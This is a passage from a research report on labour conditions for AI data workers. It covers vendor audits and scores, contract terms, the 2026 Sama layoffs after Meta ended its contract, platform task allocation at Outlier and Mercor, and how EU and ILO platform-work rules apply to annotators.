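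On the measure used in the Egyptian survey, a salaried worker who loses one week's pay in three months has an income volatility of about 12 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for one who loses a whole month's pay. Without payroll records, nobody can say which case is more typical. Nearly half of the workers surveyed had been at Appen for three years or more, so a long stay with one vendor does not guarantee an unbroken income.

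### Scores for vendors

| Vendor | Score out of 10 | Evidence from workers | What workers' contracts offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in the Loop | 6 | 19 survey replies, 6 interviews | One project at a time, as freelancers |
| Appen, Philippines | 4 | 129 survey replies, 14 interviews | Employment until the project ends, with no date |
| Sama, Kenya and Uganda | 3 | 32 interviews | Employment for a fixed term that matches the project |
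| Tinkogroup | Not published | 23 survey replies, 8 interviews | Freelance work that the company can end for any reason |

None of the three vendors with published scores earned the point for secure employment or the one for paid leave and a safety net. The highest-scoring vendor gives its annotators no employment contract, so a high total score does not reliably indicate steady work.

Sama and Appen have different names for much the same practice. Sama's workers also described the unpaid "bench" that AlgorithmWatch reported, and told Fairwork that fear of it made them work longer hours and keep quiet about problems. Sama pays no severance when it lets a fixed-term contract lapse.

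Sama has also begun to set daily targets automatically, based on a team's average performance. Workers may find a formula more predictable than targets set at a supervisor's discretion. But if the target is the average, roughly half the team will miss it on a typical day, and if people speed up to reach it, the target will rise. The effect on workers therefore depends on the details of the formula, which Sama has not published.

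Tinkogroup, which resembles an intermediate platform in some ways, has about 55 contractors, mostly in Ukraine. They work remotely for 30 to 40 hours a week and record their time in an app. They earn around 17,000 hryvnias ($387) a month, nearly twice the minimum wage but less than a living wage, and Fairwork found no delays in payment. New workers sign a non-disclosure agreement, but their other terms are only verbal for the first two months. Some did not know whether they were paid for time spent waiting for an answer or attending a meeting. Tinkogroup has since clarified its guidelines on time tracking and promised to consult workers every quarter on how it measures performance.

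### What Humans in the Loop changed

Humans in the Loop, a Bulgarian social enterprise, gives annotation and live monitoring work to refugees and people affected by conflict. It contracts some workers directly and reaches the rest through charities and small firms. At the end of the audit, these partners were in Syria, Afghanistan, Kenya and Lebanon. About 125 people were active in an average quarter, most of them in Syria.

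*Fairwork AI Ratings 2024/5* (Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company pays workers by the hour for monitoring and by the piece for annotation. To set a piece rate, a partner organisation runs a short trial with workers and calculates the average time per item. This is much better than using a client's guess, but slower workers can still earn less than the minimum. If the trial average is 30 seconds and the minimum is €5 an hour, each item pays about 4.2 cents, and someone who needs 45 seconds per item earns €3.33 an hour.

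A bigger problem was that bank charges, currency conversion and taxes reduced what subcontracted workers received from the company's minimum of €4 an hour. One worker reported losing about a quarter. When the company checked at the end of 2024, it found that people in some places could be losing up to 40 per cent, which would leave €2.40 an hour.

The company made 14 changes during the audit. The most relevant ones are:

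| | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum hourly pay | €4 | €5 |
| Fees taken from workers' pay | No limit | Partners may deduct at most 10 per cent |
| Written terms for each project | Some subcontracted workers did not receive them | Workers sign them before starting, and the company checks the signed forms before it pays the partner |
| Withdrawing after declaring oneself available | A strike; three strikes meant no offers for six months | No strike if the worker can document an emergency |
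| Complaints | Some workers could not reach the company | Every worker gets a direct email address |

If partners respect the limit on fees, a worker on the minimum will receive at least €4.50 an hour, nearly twice the previous worst case. The written terms state each project's expected length and its quality and productivity targets, which makes the work more predictable and the rules clearer, but workers still cannot learn from them when the next project will start.

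The company checks partners' compliance each quarter by asking at least 10 per cent of workers what they received, or about 13 people out of 125. A random sample of that size would almost certainly include an affected worker if a partner were overcharging one in five, but would miss them all about half the time if it were overcharging one in twenty. Workers who depend on the partner for their next project may also be reluctant to report overcharging.

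Alyanak and colleagues gave the company no point for secure employment. It hopes to move at least 1 per cent of its freelancers into its salaried core team by 2028, which at its present size could mean one or two people. Under its strike rule, workers who say they are available and then withdraw can lose work for six months, but the company owes them nothing if it has no work to give.

### How far to trust the scores

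Sama's score fell from 5 in 2023 to 3 in 2025, but working conditions did not necessarily get worse. In 2023 the researchers gave points partly for promises, but in 2025 they said they would count only policies and commitments that had led to concrete improvements. They could not confirm that Sama had kept seven of its 24 earlier promises. Sama had improved its contracts by matching their length to the project, but it had not kept its promise to make one-year contracts the default.

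The stricter rule leaves room for judgement. Fairwork accepted a newly revised overtime policy as enough evidence for the minimum-wage point, but did not consider promises about grievances enough for a management point. A company can therefore gain a point by changing a document late in an audit, before anyone knows whether managers will follow it.

The way researchers find workers probably affects the scores. Appen emailed an invitation to all its workers, and Humans in the Loop and Tinkogroup forwarded invitations. Workers who hear of an audit from their employer may be more careful about what they say, although the researchers kept their names confidential. Sama refused to allow access to its sites or a company-wide survey. Fairwork recruited Sama workers through unions, worker organisations and social media, which probably reached more people with complaints. This difference could explain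 part of the gap between Appen's and Sama's scores.

The samples are also small. The 32 people interviewed were about 1 per cent of Sama's workforce in Kenya and Uganda, and the 129 survey replies from Imus were about 9 per cent of Appen's data workers there. The auditors wanted to find out how each company works, for which a few detailed interviews can be enough, and did not try to build representative samples. One worker's verbal agreement shows that a vendor uses such agreements, but it can't be used to estimate how many vendors do.

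Most vendors have never had such an audit. Alyanak and colleagues searched company databases and websites and found 116 vendors that offer data annotation or content moderation, 86 of them founded since 2010. Nearly half of those that list their locations hire workers in India, where none of the four audits took place. Vendors choose whether to cooperate, and those with the worst conditions have good reason to decline, so conditions elsewhere may be worse than at the four audited vendors. But a vendor with good conditions might also refuse, because an audit can take more than a year.

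### What the contracts contain

In *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) obtained documents that companies had not volunteered by using the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people the right to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. They argue that the regulation also protects people outside Europe when a company with European operations handles their data. Both vendors they tested, Teleperformance and Sama, have offices in Europe.

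Five former workers who were already public critics of the industry took part as co-researchers. Three in Kenya requested documents from Teleperformance, and two in Nigeria requested them from Sama. Both companies first replied that Kenyan law applied, then released some of the documents. The process lasted from November 2024 to March 2025. Teleperformance sent one worker a broken link and directed others to payslips in accounts they could no longer open. Four of the five workers eventually received a contract or appointment letter, and both Sama workers received a non-disclosure agreement.

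| | Teleperformance | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Three months for one worker, a year for another | A year at first; one worker's later renewals included one for a single week and one for three months |
| Hours | 45 to 48 a week, on shifts that supervisors assign, plus extra hours when the business requires them | Any assigned shift, and any other time that proves necessary, without extra pay |
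| Tasks | "Customer service representative", with the job description missing | None in the contracts; one worker had a separate and vague description |
| Targets | Up to 20 per cent of salary as a bonus, for targets that the contract does not state | The same |
| Secrecy | No agreement released | Five years after the job ends, covering information about staff and operations |

These terms leave workers with little idea of their schedule or duties. A Teleperformance employee could not tell from her contract which days she would work or that she might have to moderate violent material. One worker had heard when hired that the job would be only translation.

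The bonus makes the rules unclear. Some workers said they had met their targets but never received it, so they could not work out what the company was measuring. The bonus has little effect on how steady pay is, however. If monthly pay can vary only between a salary and 120 per cent of it, volatility cannot exceed about 9 per cent. The maximum is 35 per cent where a bonus makes up half of full pay, as in Madagascar.

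The secrecy clauses could also make the rules less clear. Employees are supposed to learn the rules partly from each other, but they may be wary of comparing scores or hours if their agreement treats information about staff and operations as confidential. Sama can also ask a court to order a former worker to stay silent. Tinkogroup's contractors, however, told Fairwork that their agreement did not stop them from raising concerns.

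Some of the documents are out of date. Sama stopped moderating content in March 2023, so the moderators' contracts must be older than that. During the 2025 audit, Sama removed wording from its contract templates that had allowed work beyond standard hours without extra pay. Tighanimine and colleagues do not claim that five workers represent the industry. Their campaigning should not affect the contents of the documents, but other employees may have received better or worse terms.

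The same research group and the African Content Moderators Union also mapped the industry. Pidoux and colleagues found 17 major firms that organise data work in 43 of Africa's 55 countries, mostly for clients in North America and Europe. The map does not show how many people the firms employ in each country. A questionnaire with 81 replies found short contracts, routine overwork and wages below national averages. The union helped write the questions to serve its own organising goals, so the replies are better evidence of what its supporters experience than of how common these conditions are.

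### Why a vendor's promises can erode

Some vendors promise more than the market requires. Of the 116 vendors in the database, 19 described themselves as ethical outsourcers or as doing impact sourcing, which is outsourcing that companies present as a way to create jobs for disadvantaged people. Sama, which helped invent impact sourcing, began in 2008 as a non-profit that Leila Janah founded to "give work" to poor people. It later became a for-profit company with investors.

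Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023), in *The poverty of ethical AI*, visited three of Sama's centres in Kenya and Uganda in 2023 and found low wages, insecure work and tight discipline. They explain the gap between promise and practice by the vendor's position in the market:

1. Clients can easily replace one annotation vendor with another, and a small difference in unit cost can move a contract to another continent.
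2. Longer contracts, higher wages and better benefits raise a vendor's costs.
3. Clients care about social goals, but less than about cost and quality, according to a survey by the consultancy Accenture that the researchers cite.
4. A vendor that keeps expensive promises therefore risks losing orders and reducing its investors' returns, so it tends to cut back on them.

The researchers note that impact sourcing vendors are well placed to take short-term, intermittent orders that ordinary outsourcing firms find unattractive. If they take many such orders, their workers would have less predictable schedules than other vendors' employees, even if managers didn't intend this.

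The argument is plausible, but a study of one vendor cannot show how much of the problem comes from clients and how much from the vendor's own managers and investors. For example, workers at Sama also reported harassment and favouritism, which the market cannot explain and which would cost little to stop. The study is also not independent of the first audit of Sama, since both came out of the same project in 2023.

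The later audits are a partial test of whether competition on cost limits vendors. If it does, they should readily accept cheap improvements and resist expensive ones. Sama, Appen, Humans in the Loop and Tinkogroup made or promised 66 changes between them, many of them new policies, appeal procedures, complaint channels and contract clauses. None of the four offered permanent contracts or pay between projects, the two changes that would do most to make work steady. Sama raised its minimum salary in Kenya by only about 2 per cent. Humans in the Loop was an exception, raising its minimum by 25 per cent, though it had planned an increase before the audit. CloudFactory, another impact-sourcing vendor, now offers some Kenyan workers contracts of three or six months, which is progress, though the contracts are still short.

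Muldoon and colleagues think the erosion is avoidable. They say organised workers, civil society and regulation can resist it, and stress that clients also have to act, either voluntarily or because the law makes them responsible for their suppliers. A vendor that pays people between projects has to charge more, which is safe only if its clients accept the price or its competitors have to do the same. Fairwork now also certifies lead firms that write its standards into their agreements with suppliers. This puts pressure on the companies that set the budget, but it depends on their willingness to join.

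## Reports from projects that changed or ended

Audits cover how a company treats its workers while it has orders. Contracts and promises matter most when the orders stop, and evidence of what happens then comes mainly from news reports, legal complaints and workers' own accounts. The best-documented case is Sama, the vendor that Fairwork had audited twice.

### The end of Meta's contract with Sama

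Meta first hired Sama to label data in 2017, according to *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026). WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya’s AI Hub* (2026) reports that by 2026 Meta was Sama's biggest client and a large part of the Nairobi office worked only for Meta. On 16 April 2026 Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people there because Meta had ended a "major engagement", the Associated Press (2026) reported. Sama had tried to keep the work and failed. Most of the people affected were attached to the programme that Meta had ended, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

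Accounts of the notice period differ. The Standard's *1,100 face job losses as Meta severs ties with Kenyan content moderator* (2026) gives the end of April as the date of the layoffs, about two weeks after the announcement. HapaKenya (2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, a digital rights group advising the workers, said they had to leave the premises by 22 April, six days after the announcement. Both dates could be right, since an employer can send workers home and keep paying them until the end of the month. The Lab called the shorter period unlawful. However, employers in Kenya can pay wages in place of notice, so workers given little warning may still be paid for a longer period.

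Sama did not disclose the severance amount. Kenyan law sets a minimum of 15 days' pay for each completed year of service, on top of notice, according to WeeTracker. Vota cites research that put the average stay at Sama's delivery centre at 25 months in 2020 and pay at about $301 a month. Someone with two completed years would therefore receive at least 30 days' pay, or roughly $300. Sama also offered medical benefits and counselling.

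Even this severance depends on when a worker's contract ends. Fairwork had found that Sama paid none when it let a fixed-term contract lapse. If Sama kept to that practice, a worker whose contract ran out a week before the announcement got nothing, while a colleague with two months left was entitled to severance.

Sama told staff that Meta had made the decision. Sama's country lead, Annepeace Alwala, added that in outsourcing "client programs evolve". Neither statement explains why Meta left. WeeTracker points to Meta's investment in automation and its use of cheaper suppliers. OECD's *Meta's AI Smart Glasses Lead to Worker Harm and Privacy Violations* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, instead links the layoffs to workers revealing that they were viewing private footage from Meta's smart glasses. That entry is weak evidence because an AI system wrote the summary, which seems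 to treat all of the roughly 1,100 people who lost their jobs as having complained.

The motive matters to workers deciding whether to speak up, because if a complaint can lead a vendor to lose its main client, every employee has a reason to keep quiet. Sama's managers had made a similar connection before, when they dismissed Daniel Motaung, who had tried to organise a union in 2019. They wrote that his actions had put the relationship with Facebook at great risk, though Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues.

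Uzzi's study of the dress trade suggested that a supplier with one dominant client would have steady orders for years and then a severe break. Sama's history with Meta closely fits this pattern. The relationship lasted nine years, and staff then had at most two weeks' warning that it was ending. Sama also worked for Google, Microsoft, GM and Ford, but according to WeeTracker no other client was ready to absorb the people who had worked for Meta.

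In November, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported, based on a letter to creditors, that Sama was winding down and selling its assets. Sama blamed lawsuits in the letter, but it had lost its biggest client seven months earlier, and both probably contributed. Anyone Sama still owes money now has to claim it from a company in liquidation.

### Earlier endings at the same vendor

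Sama had about three dozen people working for OpenAI when it dropped that work in early 2022. Most of them moved to other projects that paid less, and the others lost their jobs, according to Vota. The size of a project matters because a vendor can find places for about three dozen people much more easily than for 1,108.

In January 2023 Sama told staff it was giving up content moderation and cutting about 200 jobs. The work was due to end in March, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' conduct. Staff therefore had at least seven weeks' notice, several times the notice given in 2026. The period may have been longer because Meta needed time to transfer the moderation to a new contractor. A client that is simply stopping the work has no such reason to want a long notice period.

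Moderation work moved to another vendor in 2023, and former moderators have since alleged in court that they were shut out of similar jobs with other contractors. Sama encouraged the people it was laying off to apply for its vacancies in Kenya and Uganda, and 1,500 of its staff continued to label data for Meta. Labelling looked like the safe part of the business then, but it collapsed three years later.

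### Raters of Google's AI at GlobalLogic

Employees in a rich country can get even less warning. Varsha Bansal reported in *Wired* in September 2025 that more than 200 people who evaluated and improved Google's AI products had been laid off without warning in at least two rounds the month before. They worked for GlobalLogic, the vendor that appeared in the American survey, or for its subcontractors. One rater who asked why was told only that there had been a "ramp-down" on the project.

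The layoffs came during a dispute over pay and conditions. Two workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles such cases, that GlobalLogic had fired them unfairly, one after raising the issue of pay and the other after speaking up for colleagues. Internal documents also suggested that GlobalLogic was using the raters' work to train a system to rate answers automatically. A worker who suddenly lost access would find it hard to tell whether the cause was a fall in orders, retaliation or automation.

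Google replied that GlobalLogic or its subcontractors employed the raters and were responsible for their working conditions. GlobalLogic declined to comment. In a supply chain like this, the client decides how much rating it needs but does not employ the raters, so their employer can truthfully blame the client when the amount of work changes.

### How Outlier hands out work

Outlier, the platform Scale AI uses to recruit graduates and professionals, does not need to lay anyone off. In October 2026 the research group DiPLab and Reversing.Works, a collective that analyses the software used to manage workers, published findings from 35 interviews with Outlier's European contractors. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* ("Exploited and surveilled") (Carrer, 2026) describes the findings and adds the account of a former contractor it calls Clara.

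Outlier releases tasks in batches that several workers can see at once, and the first to click on a task gets it. When a batch runs out, workers cannot tell when the next one will come, and Outlier does not pay them for waiting. This resembles first-come allocation on Mechanical Turk, although Outlier selects its workers and advertises for experts. Outlier also uses software to allocate work based on data about contractors' performance and behaviour. A worker who sees no tasks therefore cannot tell whether the client has run out of them or the software has allocated them to others.

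Each task usually has a limit of around twenty minutes, and interviewees said that Outlier halved the pay of anyone who went over it. An earlier investigation, AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, also found reduced pay for overtime in more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors. The effect depends on whether the platform halves the pay for the whole task or only for the extra minutes. For an invented task that pays $10 for up to twenty minutes, an advertised rate of $30 an hour, the results would be:

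| Time taken | Hourly pay if the whole task is halved | Hourly pay if only the extra minutes are halved |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | $30 | $30 |
| 25 minutes | $12 | $27 |
| 30 minutes | $10 | $25 |

Under the first rule, a worker who reads the instructions twice can lose more than half of her hourly pay. Clara said she tried to finish each task as fast as possible, because otherwise other people would take the next one.

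The interviewees earned about €1,200 a month on average, roughly 30 per cent less than the local cost of living. Recruitment advertisements had promised up to $30 or $40 an hour. The average does not show how much income changed from month to month.

The work could also differ from what was advertised. Down (2026), in *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*, found that Outlier had recruited people with expertise in medicine, physics and economics, but that workers then ended up collecting other people's personal data from Instagram and transcribing the soundtracks of pornography. Contractors who refuse such a task are not guaranteed another.

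The privacy group noyb used the October findings to file complaints against Scale AI in four European countries, according to its announcement, *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026). Most of the complaints concern tracking and identity checks, but noyb also asked regulators to examine how Outlier assigns tasks, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026). If they do, workers may learn what determines whether they see a batch.

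Scale AI rejected the allegations, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors consent to them (EconoTimes, *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform*, 2026). As of early November, no regulator had found any wrongdoing (Popular AI, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, 2026). Scale AI had earlier told SOMO that contributors "choose when and how much they work", as Dias reports. Contributors can choose when to log on, but they cannot choose how much they work when the batch has no tasks.

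### Changing the rate by changing the project

In November 2025, contractors for Mercor, another platform that recruits graduates and professionals, told reporters that the company had abruptly ended a project called Musen, which paid $21 an hour, and invited them to join a similar one called Nova at $16. The reports rest mainly on contractors' accounts and do not establish how closely the two projects matched. If Nova needed less skill, Mercor might have had grounds for paying less.

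For someone who worked 30 hours a week, the change would reduce weekly earnings from $630 to $480, a cut of 24 per cent. An employer would normally have to change its staff's contracts to make the same cut. A platform can close one project and open a lower-paid one, and each contractor then decides alone whether to accept.

The pay experiments on Mechanical Turk suggest why such a large cut might succeed. Dube and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.1, which implies that a client lowering pay from $21 to $16 would lose less than 3 per cent of the work. The real loss could be larger, because professionals with other sources of income may be quicker to leave than people doing small tasks.

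Platforms can also lose clients without any announcement to workers. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI began phasing out its work with Scale AI in June 2025, days after Meta invested in Scale. OpenAI said it had already been reducing the work and that Scale AI had supplied only a small fraction of its data. Contractors on an OpenAI project would have seen fewer tasks, as in any slow week. There is no public count of those who lost income, because they were not legally employees.

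### What workers record themselves

Some of the most detailed accounts come from workers. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, data workers research their own workplaces and publish what they find, with support from academics including Milagros Miceli, who also led the study of labelling in Buenos Aires and Sofia. One contributor, Michael Geoffrey Asia, wrote about working in Kenya as the person behind supposedly automated sex chatbots. Koebler (2026) interviewed him in Nairobi for *'AI Is African Intelligence'*.

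Asia spent eight hours a day annotating pornographic videos for a data-labelling company, then started a second job sending sexual messages to strangers. Software told him which character to play, and he had to switch quickly between characters. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder and eventually stopped working for AI companies. A survey question about hours or pay would have captured little of this, and a company that sells the conversations as automated has no reason to describe them. But he chose to write because of what had happened to him, and someone who found the same job tolerable would be less likely to write about it.

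Asia is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay, mental health care and an end to strict non-disclosure agreements. The association had about 800 members in 2025, according to AFP, and 1,100 by June 2026, according to WageIndicator. Its president, Joan Kinyua, a former data labeller, describes workers who sit at a laptop for hours without knowing when a task will come, but still have targets to meet.

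The association also collects examples of pay. Its vice-president, Ephantus Kanyugi, described a platform that offered $0.30 for 1,000 tasks. Even at three seconds a task, a worker would earn only $0.36 an hour. He also knew of someone with three jobs who earned less than $300 a month in total. The association has reason to choose striking examples, but readers can check the hourly calculation.

After the layoffs at Sama, the association met many workers who planned to move to online platforms or to leave Nairobi because they could no longer support themselves there. Some had come from other countries. Kinyua said in June that the association was looking for new companies to create jobs after the summer but had not found any. Edwin Mwaura, a labeller with eight years' experience who kept his job, told WageIndicator that ordinary employers do not recognise his skills.

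### The events compared

| Event | Warning | Income lost | Reason given | Ways to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sama, moderation, 2023 | At least seven weeks | Whole wage, unless rehired | The economic climate | Kenyan courts |
| Sama, Meta contract, 2026 | Six days to two weeks | Whole wage, less severance | Meta ended the contract | Kenyan courts |
| GlobalLogic, 2025 | None, according to workers | Whole wage | "Ramp-down" | Federal labour board |
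| Mercor, 2025 | Little, according to contractors | $5 an hour, or everything for those who did not return | The project had ended | No known procedure |
| Outlier, when a batch runs out | None | All pay until the next batch | None | No decision to appeal against |

Vendors did not consistently give more warning than platforms, and GlobalLogic's raters seem to have had none. However, employees have a formal dismissal they can contest. A Kenyan court ruled in June 2026 that an employer must prove a job has really become unnecessary, according to Techweez's *Labor Court Sets Tougher Bar for Firing Workers as Redundant* (2026). Of the 1,108 Sama workers, the ruling would probably most help those who had not worked on the Meta programme, since Sama could easily show that the programme had ended.

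An appeal can also take too long to help. Moderators who sued after the 2023 layoffs were still waiting for a result in April 2026, and if they win, the vendor may have nothing left to pay them. Some platform workers have fewer options than Sama's staff, who had a legal minimum to claim. SOMO reports that one platform Google used required workers to give up their right to collective legal action. The Oversight Lab said that Remotasks had disabled accounts in Kenya without notice, and that many people lost money they had already earned.

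### What reports of failures can and cannot show

A single well-documented event can show how a mechanism works. Even without a survey, the end of Meta's contract shows that one client's decision can eliminate more than a thousand vendor jobs within weeks. The accounts from Outlier show how a platform can stop paying people without dismissing them.

These reports cannot show how common such events are. The October study covered 35 of Outlier's roughly 900,000 contractors, and its researchers were looking for problems that could support legal action. The number of articles is not a guide either, because most coverage of Sama's layoffs repeats one company announcement, and most coverage of Outlier comes from one investigation and the complaints based on it.

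Journalists report failures more often than projects that run smoothly, and they may also report vendors' failures more often than platforms'. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 projects of each kind end, and workers lose their income at short notice in 20 of the vendor projects and 60 of the platform projects. Mass redundancies at vendors produce legal notices and crowds outside an office, so newspapers might cover half of the vendor cases but only a tenth of the platform cases. Readers would see ten stories about vendors and six about platforms, and might conclude that vendors treat people worse.

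The best evidence in Sama's favour is a randomised study of its jobs by the economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar, which Vota summarises. They randomly assigned 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training to training with a referral for a job at Sama, training alone, or a comparison group. Relative to the comparison group, training with a referral raised monthly earnings by 37 per cent overall and by 60 per cent for women, and cut unemployment by 10 percentage points. Training alone brought no gain in earnings or employment after two and a half years, so the benefit seems to have come from access to the job.

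People who had left Sama also reported higher earnings, which suggests that labelling skills have some value elsewhere. But the comparison was not randomised, and people who leave for a better job differ from those who stay. Sama's own figures on its former workers are weaker evidence still. The company reported that 85 per cent of them went on working or studying, but an outside review in 2016 found that only 32 per cent of the former workers it sampled had answered the company's survey. At that response rate, Sama would know of work or study for only about 27 per cent of its former workers.

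The study took place while Sama was hiring for a large client contract, and its participants left one at a time. It compared a vendor job in good years with whatever else young people in Nairobi could find, but did not compare vendors with marketplaces. The layoffs of 2026 have made it possible to compare the two. More than a thousand people lost similar jobs at once for reasons that had little to do with their performance, and some planned to move to platforms. Researchers who followed them could compare each person's monthly income, waiting time and understanding of the rules before and after the move.

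## Laws and public policies that reach marketplaces and vendors

When a vendor loses its main client or a platform runs out of tasks, workers can claim only what the law or their contract gives them. Governments can strengthen those claims by requiring platforms to treat workers as employees, or by holding lead firms responsible for conditions at their suppliers. Tubaro and colleagues argue that reclassifying workers is too narrow on its own, because vendor employees in Madagascar already have contracts and still work in precarious conditions. They suggest also requiring lead firms to check their suppliers, which could help workers in every kind of supply chain.

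The argument is only partly right. New laws on platform work do more than reclassify workers, and the laws on lead firms are too weak to support the argument.

### Four sets of rules

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, covers platform work done inside the EU. The International Labour Organization's Convention No. 193, adopted in June 2026, sets standards for platforms in countries that ratify it. France's 2017 duty-of-vigilance law and the EU's 2024 supply-chain directive require very large companies to look for abuses at their suppliers and act on them.

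| | Pay | Decisions made by software | Notice and appeal | Workers outside Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | No pay floor of its own; people who count as employees get any national minimum wage | Platforms must disclose the main factors and explain individual decisions | Written reasons by the day a suspension starts; reply to an appeal within two weeks | No |
| ILO Convention No. 193 | Full and timely payment of what is due; minimum wage for employees only | Platforms must disclose their systems and explain significant harmful decisions on request | Review of non-payment, suspension and deactivation, with human involvement | Yes, if their country ratifies |
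| French vigilance law | No specific standard | No specific rule | A channel for reporting abuses | Yes, through large companies based in France |
| EU supply-chain directive | Covers the right to a living wage or, for the self-employed, a living income | No specific rule | A complaints procedure at the lead firm | Yes, through very large companies |

All but four EU governments missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to write the Platform Work Directive into national law, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026). The four appear to be Italy, Slovakia, Estonia and Lithuania, the countries listed with *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reported that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.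 France was still drafting its law.

The delay matters because an EU directive binds governments, not private companies. A French home worker cannot sue a platform for breaking it until France passes a law to implement it, although French courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that are late. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistle-blowers, according to Simet and Bacciarelli.

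### What employee status would change

Under the directive, a court must presume that a platform employs a worker if the court finds facts that indicate direction and control. The platform then has to prove otherwise. National law determines which facts count, so the same worker could be an employee in one country and self-employed in another.

The presumption will probably help people on intermediate platforms more than those on open marketplaces. If a platform trains workers, times their tasks and cuts their pay for slowness, a court has plenty of evidence of control. On an open marketplace, workers pick their own tasks and the client sets the price, so the platform can more easily argue that it only connects them. But people who do small tasks can still be employees. Germany's Federal Labour Court decided in December 2020 that a man who checked product displays in shops and petrol stations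 through a platform had been an employee, partly because the platform's rating system rewarded people who worked continuously.

Employee status would entitle a worker to the minimum wage, but how much that adds depends on which hours count. Take the invented marketplace worker who received $36 for 4.5 paid hours and spent another 3 hours searching, qualifying and doing rejected work. With a minimum wage of $8 an hour:

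- **If only the paid hours count**, she is owed 4.5 × $8 = $36, and the platform owes her nothing more.
- **If all her hours count**, she is owed 7.5 × $8 = $60, and the platform owes her another $24.

The directive leaves that question to national law. It also does not require platforms to provide any hours, so a reclassified worker could earn the minimum wage for six hours one week and nothing the next, unless national law guarantees her hours.

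Platforms that sell data work can also avoid the rule more easily than delivery companies can, because someone in Cairo can label a photograph of a Paris street, while a courier has to be in Paris to deliver a meal there. An international marketplace that faces higher costs in France could close its French accounts, and the Venezuelan quota showed how quickly a platform can restrict one country's access. Avoiding the rule would be harder for FouleFactory, which accepts only residents of France, and for clients that need French speakers or people who know French law.

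### Explanations and appeals

The directive's rules on software may matter more to data workers than its rules on employment, because most of the software rules also protect the self-employed. A platform must tell workers which factors its automated systems use, how much weight the main ones have, and on what grounds it can close an account or refuse payment. It must do so by their first working day and again before introducing a change that affects their working conditions.

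When software makes or supports a decision, a worker can ask for an explanation and speak to a contact person with the authority to deal with it. Only a human may suspend or close an account. The platform must give written reasons by the day a suspension takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. A worker like Juan, who lost two Workerhub accounts in Venezuela without learning why, would have these rights in an EU country with such a law.

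Some evidence suggests that reviews would correct real mistakes. Simet and Bacciarelli report that nearly a third of the platform workers Human Rights Watch surveyed in Texas had been deactivated at least once, and that nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey was not about data work, and people who have had trouble with a platform may have been more willing to answer.

The rules would also help workers on platforms such as Outlier find out why they see no tasks. If software gives the tasks to other people, the platform has to explain why, because that is a decision about access to work. There may be no decision to explain if the client has stopped ordering, but workers would at least learn from an answer which of the two had happened, and so whether to wait or look elsewhere.

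Several problems would remain:

- **Rejections by clients.** The rights apply to decisions that the platform's software takes or supports. A client who looks at 100 boxes and rejects ten by hand may fall outside them.
- **Task instructions.** Platforms must explain how they judge and rank workers, but nothing obliges a client to explain whether a man pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian.
- **Advance notice.** A platform can give its reasons on the same day that it closes the account.

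The directive does not give the right to a review to self-employed people who are "business users" under an older EU regulation. That regulation concerns businesses that sell to consumers through online platforms. Data workers sell to companies, so the exclusion should rarely affect them.

One provision could reduce isolation by requiring platforms to let workers contact each other privately, through the platform or by similar means, and barring platforms from monitoring the conversations. Workers could then ask each other about a confusing instruction instead of paying to join a private group, as some Venezuelans do. Isolated workers like those in France may still not reach out.

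### Vendor staff and subcontractors

Reclassifying workers as employees does nothing for those who already are employees, as Tubaro and colleagues point out. But some vendors, such as Tinkogroup and Humans in the Loop, use freelancers, who could also benefit from a rule about employment status if their countries had one.

Some vendors may also count as platforms. The European Union defines a platform as a service that is provided at least partly at a distance, at a customer's request, and that organises people's paid work using automated monitoring or decision-making. Mondaq's *The EU Platform Work Directive* warns that many businesses may fall within this definition without realising it. A vendor in Sofia that sends images to home workers and scores their work automatically could be a platform, but an office where a supervisor hands out the work and checks it by eye probably could not.

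Under this boundary, two annotators could use the same software with the same automatic targets, but only the one whose firm counts as a platform could demand an explanation. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* describes this gap and asks whether the ILO's new standards could also serve as a benchmark for conventional workplaces.

The directive requires governments to ensure that people who work through an intermediary have the same protection as those who deal with the platform directly, if necessary by making both the platform and the intermediary liable. This may apply to Microsoft's UHRS, which workers reach through firms such as Clickworker and Appen. If UHRS counts as a platform, a rater in Spain should have the same rights whichever firm she signed up with.

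The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, has proposed requiring delivery platforms to employ their riders directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support a ban on subcontracted labour in food delivery. The same rule for data work would abolish managed vendors, because developers would have to employ annotators directly. It would answer the complaint that outside workers have no claim on the lead firm's profits. But a German law could hardly require Meta to employ people in Nairobi, and developers might respond by sending more of their work abroad.

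### Workers outside Europe

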